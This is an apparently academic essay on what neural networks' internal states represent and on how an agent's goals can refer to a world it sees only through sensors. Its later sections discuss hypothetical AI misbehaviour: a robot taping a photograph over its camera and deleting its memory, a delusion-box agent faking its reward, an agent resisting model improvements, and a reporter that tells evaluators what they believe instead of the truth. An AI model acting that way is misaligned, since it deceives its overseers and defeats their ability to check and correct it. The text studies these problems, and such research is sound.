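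The two sides agree on most of the facts about our robot. After being carried, it waits in the wrong room although none of its parts is broken. To explain this, we have to mention that its memory normally matches its location and now doesn't. Hutto and Myin can accept this explanation and still deny that the memory represents anything falsely. On Mann and Pain's view, if the memory is *supposed* to match the location and doesn't, it is already a false representation.

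Rats that plan routes are a harder case for Brooks's approach. A rat resting in one corner of a box can't use the world itself as a model of a path to food on the other side, because the places along that path aren't affecting its senses in the right order. Its place cells still fire in that order. Hutto and Myin could still say that these cells guide the rat without having content, but they would then have to accept that a state without content can serve much of the function of a map.

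## What the internal states of trained networks are about

Researchers can record only a small share of the cells in a rat's brain, and they don't know everything the rat has experienced. With an artificial neural network, they can save every training example, read every internal number and change any of those numbers while the network runs. If they also wrote the program that produced the training data, they know the true state of the world at every step.

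### A game board inside a network

Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained small transformers on up to 40 million games of Othello and variants of it. The networks learned to predict the next move from lists of moves, with an arbitrary symbol for each square, and received neither the rules nor any description of the board.

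The researchers used linear probes, like those that recovered belief states from transformers, to test whether the networks tracked the board. The probes could accurately read what was on each square in every version of the game.

Researchers can also use a probe to edit the network's internal state. If adding a certain list of numbers to that state changes the probe's output to an opponent's disc on square C3, it may also make the network play as if one were there. Chawla and colleagues made such edits and checked whether the network predicted the moves that would be legal on the edited board. In networks that had learned two versions of the game, edits based on one version's probe worked nearly as well in the other, even when the second version removed trapped discs instead of changing their colour. The networks had evidently learned a single format for representing boards in both games.

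The first experiment of this kind already used both methods. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million random legal games of Othello. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they picked one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data. The best probe got 1.7% of the board's squares wrong, while similar probes of an untrained network got about 26% wrong.

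They then edited one square in each of 1,000 positions. The edits reduced the average difference between the network's predictions and the legal moves on the altered boards from 2.68 moves to 0.12. For another 1,000 positions, which no legal game could reach, the difference fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

Li and colleagues needed a nonlinear probe because they classified each square as black, white or empty. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a linear probe is enough to tell whether a square holds a disc of the player about to move, an opponent's disc or nothing. In those terms, the rules are the same for both players. A probe can therefore fail because researchers test for different variables from those the network encodes, as with a ball's size and brightness. Yuan and Søgaard's *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*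 (2025) found the board layout in seven language models, with up to 99% accuracy.

One of the 2026 networks learned ordinary Othello together with a copy in which a fixed code had scrambled the symbols for the squares. The network stored the two games' boards in almost the same way, apart from a rotation. The directions that marked the same square in each game had an average similarity of only 0.03, where 1 means identical, but rotating one set raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled probes. When Chawla and colleagues rotated the internal state partway through an ordinary game, the network predicted the right moves for the scrambled game almost perfectly.

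The network's internal board therefore has the same structure whichever symbols go in, and that structure can't determine which real squares the symbols stand for. Rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees changes neither the opening position nor the rules, so the internal board would match a real one equally well in either orientation. The connection between a symbol and a particular square lies outside the network, in the program that generated the games or in the habits of players who write "C5" for a certain place on the board.

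### Information, use and error

A successful probe puts a lower limit on how much information an internal state carries about the variable the probe predicts. Given the state, the remaining uncertainty about that variable can't exceed the probe's average loss, measured in bits. If a probe predicts which of four equally likely rooms a robot is in with an average loss of 0.5 bits, the state carries at least 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify the room.

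But the network may not use this information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) uses the data-processing inequality to show that, under a mild assumption, a language model's internal state contains exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. Similarly, a list of Othello moves determines the board, so any network that keeps the whole list has the information, even if it never computes where the discs are. Even information in a usable format may go unused, as Baker and colleagues point out. A rat's brain might contain details of a maze wall's texture in a usable format, although the rat only needs to find the food.

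The philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned similar ideas into experimental tests. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for a pattern of internal activity to represent a property:

- **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The pattern can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

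A successful probe meets the first condition. To test the second, researchers weaken the information about the property, leave everything else alone, and check whether performance gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model has to continue "The man with the children". Before the change, it gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it uses information about whether the subject is singular, weakening that information might bring both to 50%. A switch from "is" to "was" would not be evidence that the model uses this information.

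To illustrate a test for misrepresentation, Harding imagines a model that wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers would edit the model's internal state until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the model then accepts the sentence, the original state had misrepresented the word.

These tests are hard to carry out exactly. Nobody knows in advance how the rest of a network uses a given state, so the change should affect every plausible probe for the property. The state may also carry information about other properties, which the change should preserve. Harding accepts that real experiments can only approximate these requirements.

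The Othello edits are good evidence that the network uses its internal board, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes them to confirm that the board helps cause the network's predictions. The edits also show that the network will choose moves to fit a false board if it has one. But they made accurate boards false, whereas Harding's test for misrepresentation would start from an illegal move, correct the square that the network had wrong and see whether the move changed.

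We can also apply this test to the robot that somebody carried from room 3 to room 4, where its counter still reads "3". If we change the reading to "4", the robot moves on and reaches its charger three moves later. So the counter misrepresented the room, not the number of moves since the robot last saw red, which it already had right. This verdict depends on our saying that the robot's task is to recharge. Harding deliberately stipulates the task, and so avoids the question of what gives a system its task.

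*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general, because each applies only to a particular task. It also rejects the third condition, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so the possibility of error needn't be part of a test for representation. But without the third condition, the first two may not account for errors at all, because information in Dretske's sense is never false, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) also notes.

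### A street map that doesn't fit together

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, based on real taxi rides. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, a second from 31 million routes that were shortest after the researchers varied the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from 91 million random walks.

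All three networks nearly always predicted a legal turn, and a linear probe could usually recover the current intersection. But many different states can allow the same next turn, so the researchers looked further ahead. They used the principle behind the ε-transducer, that two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same futures. This gave them two tests:

- **Compression.** If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both.
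- **Distinction.** If two routes lead to different states, the network should find the continuations that are legal after one but not the other.

They also forced the networks to take detours, by replacing some of their turns with other legal ones:

| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes with detours at 1% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
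| shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% |
| shortest, with varied street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% |
| random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% |

A network with the true map would score 1 on both tests and complete every route. When detours affected 10% of turns, the first two networks completed fewer than one route in ten.

The researchers then tried to draw the map implied by the third network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would have to pass above nearby streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the rate the network made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors don't explain the distortions.

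Yet this network also coped best with detours. Even when they affected half of all turns, 97% of its routes were valid. The compression test is strict. It counts a network as inconsistent if the network gives an illegal turn more than a 1% chance after one route but not after another route to the same intersection, even though the network might hardly ever take that turn. A network can therefore score 0.50 and still navigate well. But the score does show that this network's predictions depend on the route it took to an intersection as well as on the intersection itself, which the probe's 99% accuracy does not show.

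The training data probably explains much of the difference between the networks. A network trained only on shortest routes seldom sees two ways to reach the same place, so it has little reason to learn that they end there. Random walks provide many such examples. Othello networks showed the same contrast. One trained on random games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as the researchers forced it to make unexpected moves.

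The results for Othello and Manhattan conflict less than they seem to, because "world model" has several meanings, as Zhu also complains. Chawla and colleagues use it for an internal state from which one can reconstruct the state of the world. The taxi networks mostly have such a state, but they lack a consistent set of rules for what can happen next.

### Orbits without gravity

Kepler described the paths of the planets, and Newton later explained them by gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the force that explains them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999).

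They then gave it some further training on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton's law,

F = G m₁ m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the bodies and G is a constant. With the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, the researchers used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. It found a different formula for the network's predictions in each of five samples. None was Newton's, and three of the five left out distance altogether. A simple method that had the true positions, velocities and masses to work with led to the right law every time.

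That comparison was somewhat unfair because the simple method was given the planet's mass, which the network couldn't learn from positions because a planet's own mass barely affects its orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including the force at two points of every test orbit in the further training, since only the distance changes within an orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose masses can both be worked out from their movements. That network did no better, and the formula that best fit its predictions was F ∝ m₁ ÷ eʳ.

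The same study tested networks that had learned Othello. After further training on small sets of examples, they tended to give the same answers for different boards that allowed the same next moves. Such boards may allow different moves later, so treating them alike discards information needed to predict further ahead. But the original training did help a transformer learn to tell which colour had more discs on the board. It was right 96% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves and 75% of the time if it had not.

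*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure with orbits to details of the network's design. The 2025 network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so at the start of training it treated neighbouring positions as no more related than distant ones. It never fully learned which positions were close together. A linear probe for the coordinates reached an R² of only 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network without a reliable record of positions is unlikely to work out a force that depends on distance.

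Liu and colleagues therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to its training data so that small errors wouldn't build up. It then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. To get Newton's approach, they also had to limit how far back it could look. For short time steps Δt, the next position is approximately

xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + a (Δt)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term bends the path towards the sun, and the acceleration a comes from the gravitational force. A network that sees a long stretch of orbit can extend the ellipse without computing the acceleration, but networks that see only the most recent positions have to compute it, and these formed representations of the force.

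This is a simpler problem than the original one. In the orbits that Liu and colleagues describe, a single planet circles a sun whose mass is always the same, so the planet's current position determines its acceleration. The researchers also knew which law they were looking for when they chose the restrictions. For a lone planet, Kepler's description and Newton's predict the same positions, so a network that fits ellipses describes the orbits correctly. The two descriptions differ only on other tasks, such as predicting forces.

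### When different networks agree

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks train on images and others on text. In late 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether the representations converge, and in what respect.

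One way to measure agreement between an image network and a language model is to give 1,024 pictures to the first and their captions to the second. For each picture, we list the ten others whose internal states in the image network are closest to its own, and we do the same for its caption in the language model. The score is the average fraction of items the two lists share. Unrelated networks would score about 10 ÷ 1,023, or 1%. Other measures compare the whole pattern of similarities among all the items.

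Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why the internal states of large networks can look more alike than they are. When networks have many internal numbers and are compared on few test items, global measures of similarity give even unrelated networks a positive score. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, and the more layers there are, the better that match will be by chance.

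They corrected for both by shuffling the captions, so that each one belonged to the wrong picture, and repeating the whole analysis many times. If s is the real score and τ is a score that only about 5% of shuffled analyses exceed, the corrected score is

(s − τ) ÷ (1 − τ)

or zero if this is negative. For example, a raw score of 0.40 falls to 0.14 if shuffled captions often reach 0.30.

After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its global agreement with image networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 across 204 pairs of networks. The correlation between ability and the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Video networks showed a similar pattern, although the small ones had little agreement with any language model. Gröger and colleagues conclude that as networks become more capable, their representations increasingly match in which items are neighbours,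 but not in how far apart the items are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

Two replies appeared within months. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates the scale of a comparison from what it compares. It reports that relations between items converge globally as well as locally, but exact distances converge much less. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the global trend can disappear because of how the correction handles the best match between layers. They consider global convergence an open question.

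Even complete agreement between networks wouldn't show that they were accurate. Networks trained on similar pictures and texts can share the errors in them, just as two maps copied from the same faulty survey share its mistakes. Agreement about neighbours also doesn't show which variables the networks use. If one network represents balls by size and brightness, and another by a rotation that mixes the two, the distances between balls are the same, so each ball has the same neighbours in both.

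### Whether words learned from text refer to anything

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark applied linear probes to the internal states of Llama 2 language models as the models processed names. From these states they could estimate roughly where a place was on the globe or when a historical figure had lived. The models had learned from text alone, which raises the question of whether such a state is about the city of Paris or only about the word "Paris" and the words that tend to accompany it.

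Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually replies in place of one of them. This works for small talk. Then the other islander meets an angry bear and asks how to build a weapon from sticks. The octopus has never come across a stick or a bear, and Bender and Koller think it would have nothing useful to say.

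With enough messages, Bender and Koller's octopus might do better than they expected. The Othello and Llama 2 results show that text can carry a lot of information about the structure of the things it describes. But Bender and Koller could accept this and still deny that the octopus knows what the words refer to, because an internal map of places could match many other things with the same structure. This is Newman's objection again.

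As Harding describes, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, and separately Ellie Pavlick, have suggested that an internal state gets its content from its role among other states. For example, the state for "Paris" would get its content from its links with the states for "France", "capital" and "Seine". This account works well for relations between concepts, but on its own it doesn't connect any of them to the world, so Pavlick adds a causal theory to explain reference.

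Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière call this the vector grounding problem, because the states are vectors, or lists of numbers. They agree that roles alone can't solve it. They argue that a state can be about the world only if the system has a task that involves the world. Predicting the next word isn't obviously such a task. But developers also train language models to give answers that people judge to be true or helpful, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think this training can provide one.

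Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue instead that a language model's words may refer to things in the way people's words do, through a linguistic community. Most people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet they refer to elms when they say "elm" because they belong to a community that includes experts. The text a model learns from is more than form, since people wrote it about particular things. The model is causally connected to trees through the people who wrote about them, unlike Putnam's brain in a vat, whose machinery came about by chance.

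Their argument is mainly about the words a model produces. A photocopy of a letter about Paris also contains a word that refers to Paris, but nothing inside the photocopier is about the city. So someone could accept that a language model's sentences are about the world but doubt that its internal states are.

### What the theories of content imply

Suppose nearly everyone who writes about a town puts it on the wrong bank of a river. A model that only predicts text will do best if its internal state puts the town there too, and worse if the state tracks the true location. Under Shea's test, a state is about the thing whose correlation with the state would help most if it were stronger. This suggests that the model's state is about what people write.

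Now suppose the model also learns to plan routes, and a plan counts as a success only if a driver arrives. Tracking the true location now improves performance, so the same test favours content about the town. Human judges are less reliable than the driver, because if they share the writers' mistake, they will reward the model for repeating it.

The table applies the main theories to a model that has only learned to predict text, and to our robot's counter:

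| What gives a state its content | State of a text-only model on reading "Paris" | Counter reading "3" |
|---|---|---|
| what it correlates with | the word, the city, its location and much else, with no possibility of error | the room, the moves and much else, with no possibility of error |
| what its producer responds to (Neander) | patterns in the text so far | the red room was two moves ago |
| what explains the success of its consumer or its task (Millikan, Shea) | how texts about Paris continue | "charger here" or "I am in room 3" |
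| what learning would make it indicate better (Buckner) | how texts about Paris continue | room 3, if the robot can learn from its surprises |
| a structure that the system uses | a place within a network of relations, which may be between words or between cities | a place in a ring of four rooms |
| an observer's best interpretation (Dennett) | words or places, whichever makes its behaviour easier to predict | rooms, or anything else with the same cycle |

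Some of the entries for the text-only model are open to challenge. One could reply to the third row that texts about Paris continue as they do largely because of where Paris is, so the city helps explain the model's success. Shea similarly chose flies over specks as the content of the frog's signal because flies explain the frog's success more directly. In next-word prediction, however, what people write is the more direct explanation of the model's success. The city's location explains it only if we add that people usually get the location right.

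Buckner's theory also distinguishes a model in training from one whose developers have stopped changing it. During training, errors adjust the model's internal states. Afterwards, the model may still detect a mistake within a conversation, but doing so does not permanently change the network. Whether its states keep their content then depends on whether we count the learning it could still do if training resumed.

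If an engineer connected a text-only model to our robot's wheels and colour sensor, the theories would differ on when the model's states began to be about rooms. An observer could interpret the states as being about rooms as soon as doing so helped predict where the robot would go. On Shea's account, the states would need to have contributed to an outcome that training or the engineer's design had established, such as reaching the charger. On Neander's account, they would represent at most colours and movements, unless training had shaped the network to respond to the rooms themselves.

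## Goals about the world in an agent that sees only its sensors

An agent's goals, like its representations, are about something. Suppose an engineer builds a robot to keep a diamond safe overnight, and the robot learns about the diamond only through a camera. The engineer cares about the diamond, not the camera's picture of it, so the robot's goal has to be about something it never observes directly.

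Such a goal can run into two different problems. Sometimes the robot lacks information. The diamond is either safe or not, but the observations don't show which, and a better camera may supply the missing information. At other times, nothing determines which world states would count as achieving the goal, and a better camera can't settle that.

### Three goals for a robot with a camera

The robot picks the plan with the highest expected utility. Its utility could depend on any of these:

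- **Observations.** Utility is 1 if the camera shows the diamond in the morning, and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Estimates.** Utility is the probability that the robot itself will assign, in the morning, to the diamond being there.
- **World states.** Utility is 1 if the diamond is there in the morning, and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose the robot's model gives the diamond a 90% chance of surviving the night if the robot stands guard, and 30% if it doesn't. Instead of standing guard, the robot can tape a photograph of the diamond over the lens. It can also delete its memory of having done so. The expected utilities are:

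| Plan | Observations | Estimates | World states |
|---|---|---|---|
| stand guard | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| tape up the photograph | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| tape up the photograph and delete the memory | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

If the robot's utility is defined over its observations, it should tape a photograph of the diamond to the camera, so that the camera is certain to show a diamond. If its utility is defined over its estimates of the world, the photograph alone doesn't help, because the robot remembers taping it there. But if it also deletes that memory, it will see a diamond in the morning and have no reason to doubt that it's real. The robot should stand guard over the diamond only if its utility is defined over states of the world.

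The last two columns differ only in the last row. If a robot updates by Bayes' rule and keeps its memory, its later estimates will on average equal the probability it assigns now. It can't expect to raise them by fooling its camera, only by interfering with its own memory or model.

Defining the robot's utility over world states doesn't give it any extra access to the world. It still has to rely on its own beliefs, but it judges plans by the beliefs it has while planning, not by those it will have in the morning.

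Behaviour may not reveal which kind of utility function an agent has. A robot that has never discovered tape will stand guard in all three cases. Also, for any utility function U over world states, we can define another over histories:

U*(h) = Σₛ P(s | h) U(s)

The history includes the robot's own actions, so U* takes the photograph into account. As long as the robot's memory is safe, U and U* lead to the same choices. They can lead to different choices if an engineer replaces the model P with a better one. A robot with U then re-evaluates its plans, while a robot with U* keeps valuing the same histories as before.

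### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study a general form of tampering. Each agent has access to a "delusion box" between the environment and its sensors. At each step the agent chooses a program d, which turns the real observation into the one it receives. At first, d changes nothing.

A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward, a number from 0 to 1, as part of its observation. It can therefore program the box to show a reward of 1 for ever. Suppose the agent thinks that the box exists with probability p, and that if so, its average reward without using the box would be r̄. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most p r̄ + (1 − p), even if the agent would get the full reward in every world that has no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

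p > 1 ÷ (2 − r̄)

An agent with an r̄ of 0.5 needs to be about 67% sure, and one that already does well, with an r̄ of 0.9, needs to be about 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as sure as necessary.

They argue, without full proofs, that two other kinds of agent will use the box. An agent whose goal is to observe a certain result will use the box to produce that observation if this is quicker than achieving the result. An agent that wants to predict its observations will replace them with predictable ones. But an agent that wants to learn as much as possible will not keep using the box, because it learns little from observations it wrote itself.

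The reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward and still let all other information through. That information matters if something in the environment could alter the agent's code and so stop the reward. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case of this kind, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to survive.

The agent with the faked reward may know everything relevant about what is happening outside the box. Its goal is also definite, but that goal is about the reward signal rather than what its designers cared about.

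### Utility calculated from a model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a remedy in which the agent first infers a model of its environment from its observations and actions, then calculates utility from that model's hidden states. Hibbard compares this with caring about dogs that are out of sight. Hibbard believes they are resting in the kitchen and wants them to be well, not just to seem well.

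In Hibbard's first example, the world consists of three switches. The agent can see two of them and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the position of the third. The hidden switch always copies the position that one of the visible switches had a step earlier. That visible switch follows a fixed rule, except one time in a hundred. The agent can replace what it sees with anything it likes, but it would then gradually lose track of the switches and end up guessing right only half the time. An agent that has learned the correct model therefore does not alter its observations.

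This goal is unusually favourable because the agent can score only by knowing the truth. Hibbard notes that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would have no further reason to observe. The agent's utility also depends on a history that records its use of the box, which rules out the last row of our table. Hibbard separately proves that, under certain assumptions, agents that can modify themselves will not choose to do so.

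*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines a similar idea in a grid world where an agent has to collect diamonds. The agent sees four squares at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can also stick pictures of diamonds to its lens. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent gets the most reward by covering all four squares of its view with these pictures and then going to the goal area.

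Basing the reward on the agent's beliefs can prevent this, under two conditions. The agent's observations must sometimes contain enough information to show whether it has really collected the diamonds. The reward function must also interpret the content of the agent's beliefs correctly. For example, the agent's model might encode 90% confidence that the diamond is safe as (0.9, 0.1), and after further training encode the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still used the old code would reward the agent for losing the diamond. An agent that foresaw this might try to stop people from improving its model.

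Hibbard's proposal has the same weak point. The designer must write the utility function before the agent learns its model, so can only describe what to look for, such as "the switch that the agent can't see" or "John Smith's health". The learned model may contain no match for the description, or several. Hibbard accepts that the agent may then fail, but expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work.

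### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* discusses AI systems that are supposed to serve a person's goals, which are defined in that person's model of the world. People mostly care about things they infer rather than observe, such as whether their friends are happy. They also care about the things themselves, not their estimates of them. To help, the AI system needs to determine what, if anything, in the world or in its own model corresponds to the variables in the person's model.

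In some of Wentworth's examples, it is clear what the person wants, and only information is missing. Suppose an AI system shows somebody pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. They rank worlds low if they see mass graves, but they overlook massacres that don't appear in the pictures. The system may conclude that people want killings to stay out of the news. Somebody might also pay to have their name engraved on a spacecraft leaving the solar system, and never find out whether it was.

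In other examples, it is unsettled what the goal means. Somebody may want ghosts to be happy, but if ghosts don't exist, no amount of observation will show the system which state of the world would satisfy this wish. The difficulty is more general, because a system with a better model than ours may describe the world in quite different terms. Its predictions will be poor if it plans with our model, but the things we care about may not appear in its own.

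Abram Demski adds that the system should take a person's beliefs into account as well as their goals. If the system is sure that the moon is made of blue cheese and the person has no reason to trust it on this, it may make plans the person would rightly reject, even if it represents their goals correctly. Since people hold many false beliefs, Demski suggests using the beliefs they would endorse on reflection.

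Demski also distinguishes variables that are only useful tools from those we take to be real. "Depression", for example, groups symptoms that tend to occur together, which lets us predict what will help a patient. A system that tracked the symptoms separately might lose nothing important to someone who uses the word only in this way. But if someone thinks of depression as a single underlying condition, the system's model would also need something that corresponds to that condition.

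One reader of Wentworth's post objected that an advanced AI system will learn what people mean by their words, so its model will contain variables for the things they care about. Wentworth replied that designers must also know which variables these are, or have some other way to direct the system towards them. The reader answered that this is a separate problem of motivation, since an alien might understand human happiness completely and still not care about it.

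Another objection was that the system could do what would make ghosts happy if they existed. That may work for an isolated belief, but Demski asks us to imagine a person who justifies almost everything they do by the happiness of their ancestors' spirits. If they learned that there were no spirits, they would have to work out what to care about instead, and they might not be able to work that out from their old goal.

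A third reader doubted that people have one true set of values to point to, just as π has no one true approximation as a fraction (22/7 is simpler, but 355/113 is closer). Wentworth replied that we can describe a robot at many levels, from atoms to software, and still mean something definite by "the utility function that I programmed into it". But this comparison is less convincing for people, because nobody programmed a utility function into them.

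### When an agent replaces its model

An agent's goal can become unclear when the agent adopts a new model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. Suppose an agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer has an obvious meaning.

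An agent whose goal is about its observations avoids the crisis, because its sensors stay the same when its model changes. But this kind of goal can also lead a robot to tape a photograph over its camera. De Blanc therefore looks for a way to translate goals about world states.

The translation uses a map φ that assigns to each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it corresponds to:

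U_new(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) U_old(s′)

De Blanc chooses φ by comparing only the structure of the two models, ignoring the names of their states. A second map goes from the old model to the new one. If we translate a state into the other model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, we should get nearly the same prediction as we would in the original model. The two models should also predict the same observations for the agent. These conditions are an approximate form of bisimulation, and a computer searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total error.

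In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that there are five locations. The best map that the search found gives the following translation, with figures rounded to one decimal place. The third row is de Blanc's original goal, and the fourth is a goal we can add for comparison:

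| New location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding old location | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, equally | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was old location 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end survives without loss. The other goal gives the middle of the new corridor a utility of 0.5, even though the agent may know exactly where it is and how the corridor is laid out. The 0.5 reflects a gap in the old goal, which didn't define how good it would be to stand in the middle because the old model had no middle location.

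Both problems can occur together. Suppose the robot's goal in colouring B, where rooms 1 and 3 are red, is to stop in room 3. An engineer replaces its floor plan with one that labels the rooms P, Q, R and S, with P and R red. Room 3 could be P or R, and only information outside both models, such as where the charger was when the robot acquired its goal, could show which. Even if that information showed that room 3 was R, the robot still couldn't tell whether it was in R or P.

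De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. A review published with *The Pointers Problem* suggests preparing the translations in advance. The agent's goal refers to a rough model with many details left open, and every detailed model the agent considers comes with a map back to the rough one. This prevents a crisis as long as the true model refines the rough one.

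### Asking a model what it knows

People could ask a machine where the diamond is and judge its plans themselves, instead of giving it a goal about the diamond. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a vault where an AI system operates the security equipment. The system's predictor predicts what the camera will show under each plan. People pick out the predictions that look good, and the system learns to choose plans that lead to such predictions. But some of those plans may look good only because they interfere with the camera.

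To predict the video correctly in these cases, the predictor has to account for the interference, so its internal state must reflect it in some way. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting the system to report such facts. In the simplest approach, developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

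At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training:

- **The direct translator** converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, for example, the translator can work out from this whether the diamond is in the vault or in a robber's bag.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

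If a robber leaves a convincing picture in front of the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is still there. The training data contain no such cases, because people couldn't label them reliably. Suppose people label 1,000 training questions. If all their labels are correct, both reporters get a perfect score. If ten are wrong, the simulator still gets a perfect score, but the translator loses ten points because its correct answers to those questions are marked wrong.

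Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might find plans that fool every sensor.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this argument into theorems. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most probable. They prove that for a sufficiently capable and well-informed agent, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. It might therefore seem enough to reward true answers. But the reward depends on an evaluator's best guess, and this leads to two results:

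- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that maximises its reward under all conditions will say what the evaluator believes.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that says what the evaluator believes.

The second result applies to training methods that select agents only by how well they do in training. It shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but not how likely dishonesty is. It also doesn't rule out getting honesty from methods that examine the network's internals, or that are more likely to produce translators for some other reason, perhaps because translators are simpler.

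*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a separate network to interpret a model's internal states. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona within the model, which can draw on those states directly. The 2026 paper also cites earlier experiments in which linear probes recovered correct answers from the internal states of models that were giving wrong ones. But the researchers could check the probes against known answers, which people can't do in the hard cases.

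*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under oversight that ranges from poor to good, and tells the model how good the oversight is. In use, it asks the model for the answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. The model might learn from the trend that better evaluators come closer to the truth. It might also learn to simulate a very careful person, who would still miss the best-hidden tampering.

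In all these cases, the person watching the video lacks information that the predictor has, and the developers don't know which kind of reporter they have trained. What the predictor's states represent is a separate question. *core assumptions of elk* argues that the problem is solvable only if the diamond is a natural concept for the predictor as well as for people. If it isn't, there may be no natural difference between translating the predictor's state and simulating a person. Friedl and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that the agent and its developers use the same variables, and they ask what would count as an honest answer if a question matched nothing in the agent's model.

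The states of a network that has learned only to predict video may be about future images, just as the states of a text-only model may be about texts. The network would then have no beliefs about the diamond to report. People who want to protect the diamond could still use the network's state if it reliably varies with whether the diamond is in the vault. They would read it as they read a thermometer, and supply the concept of a diamond themselves.
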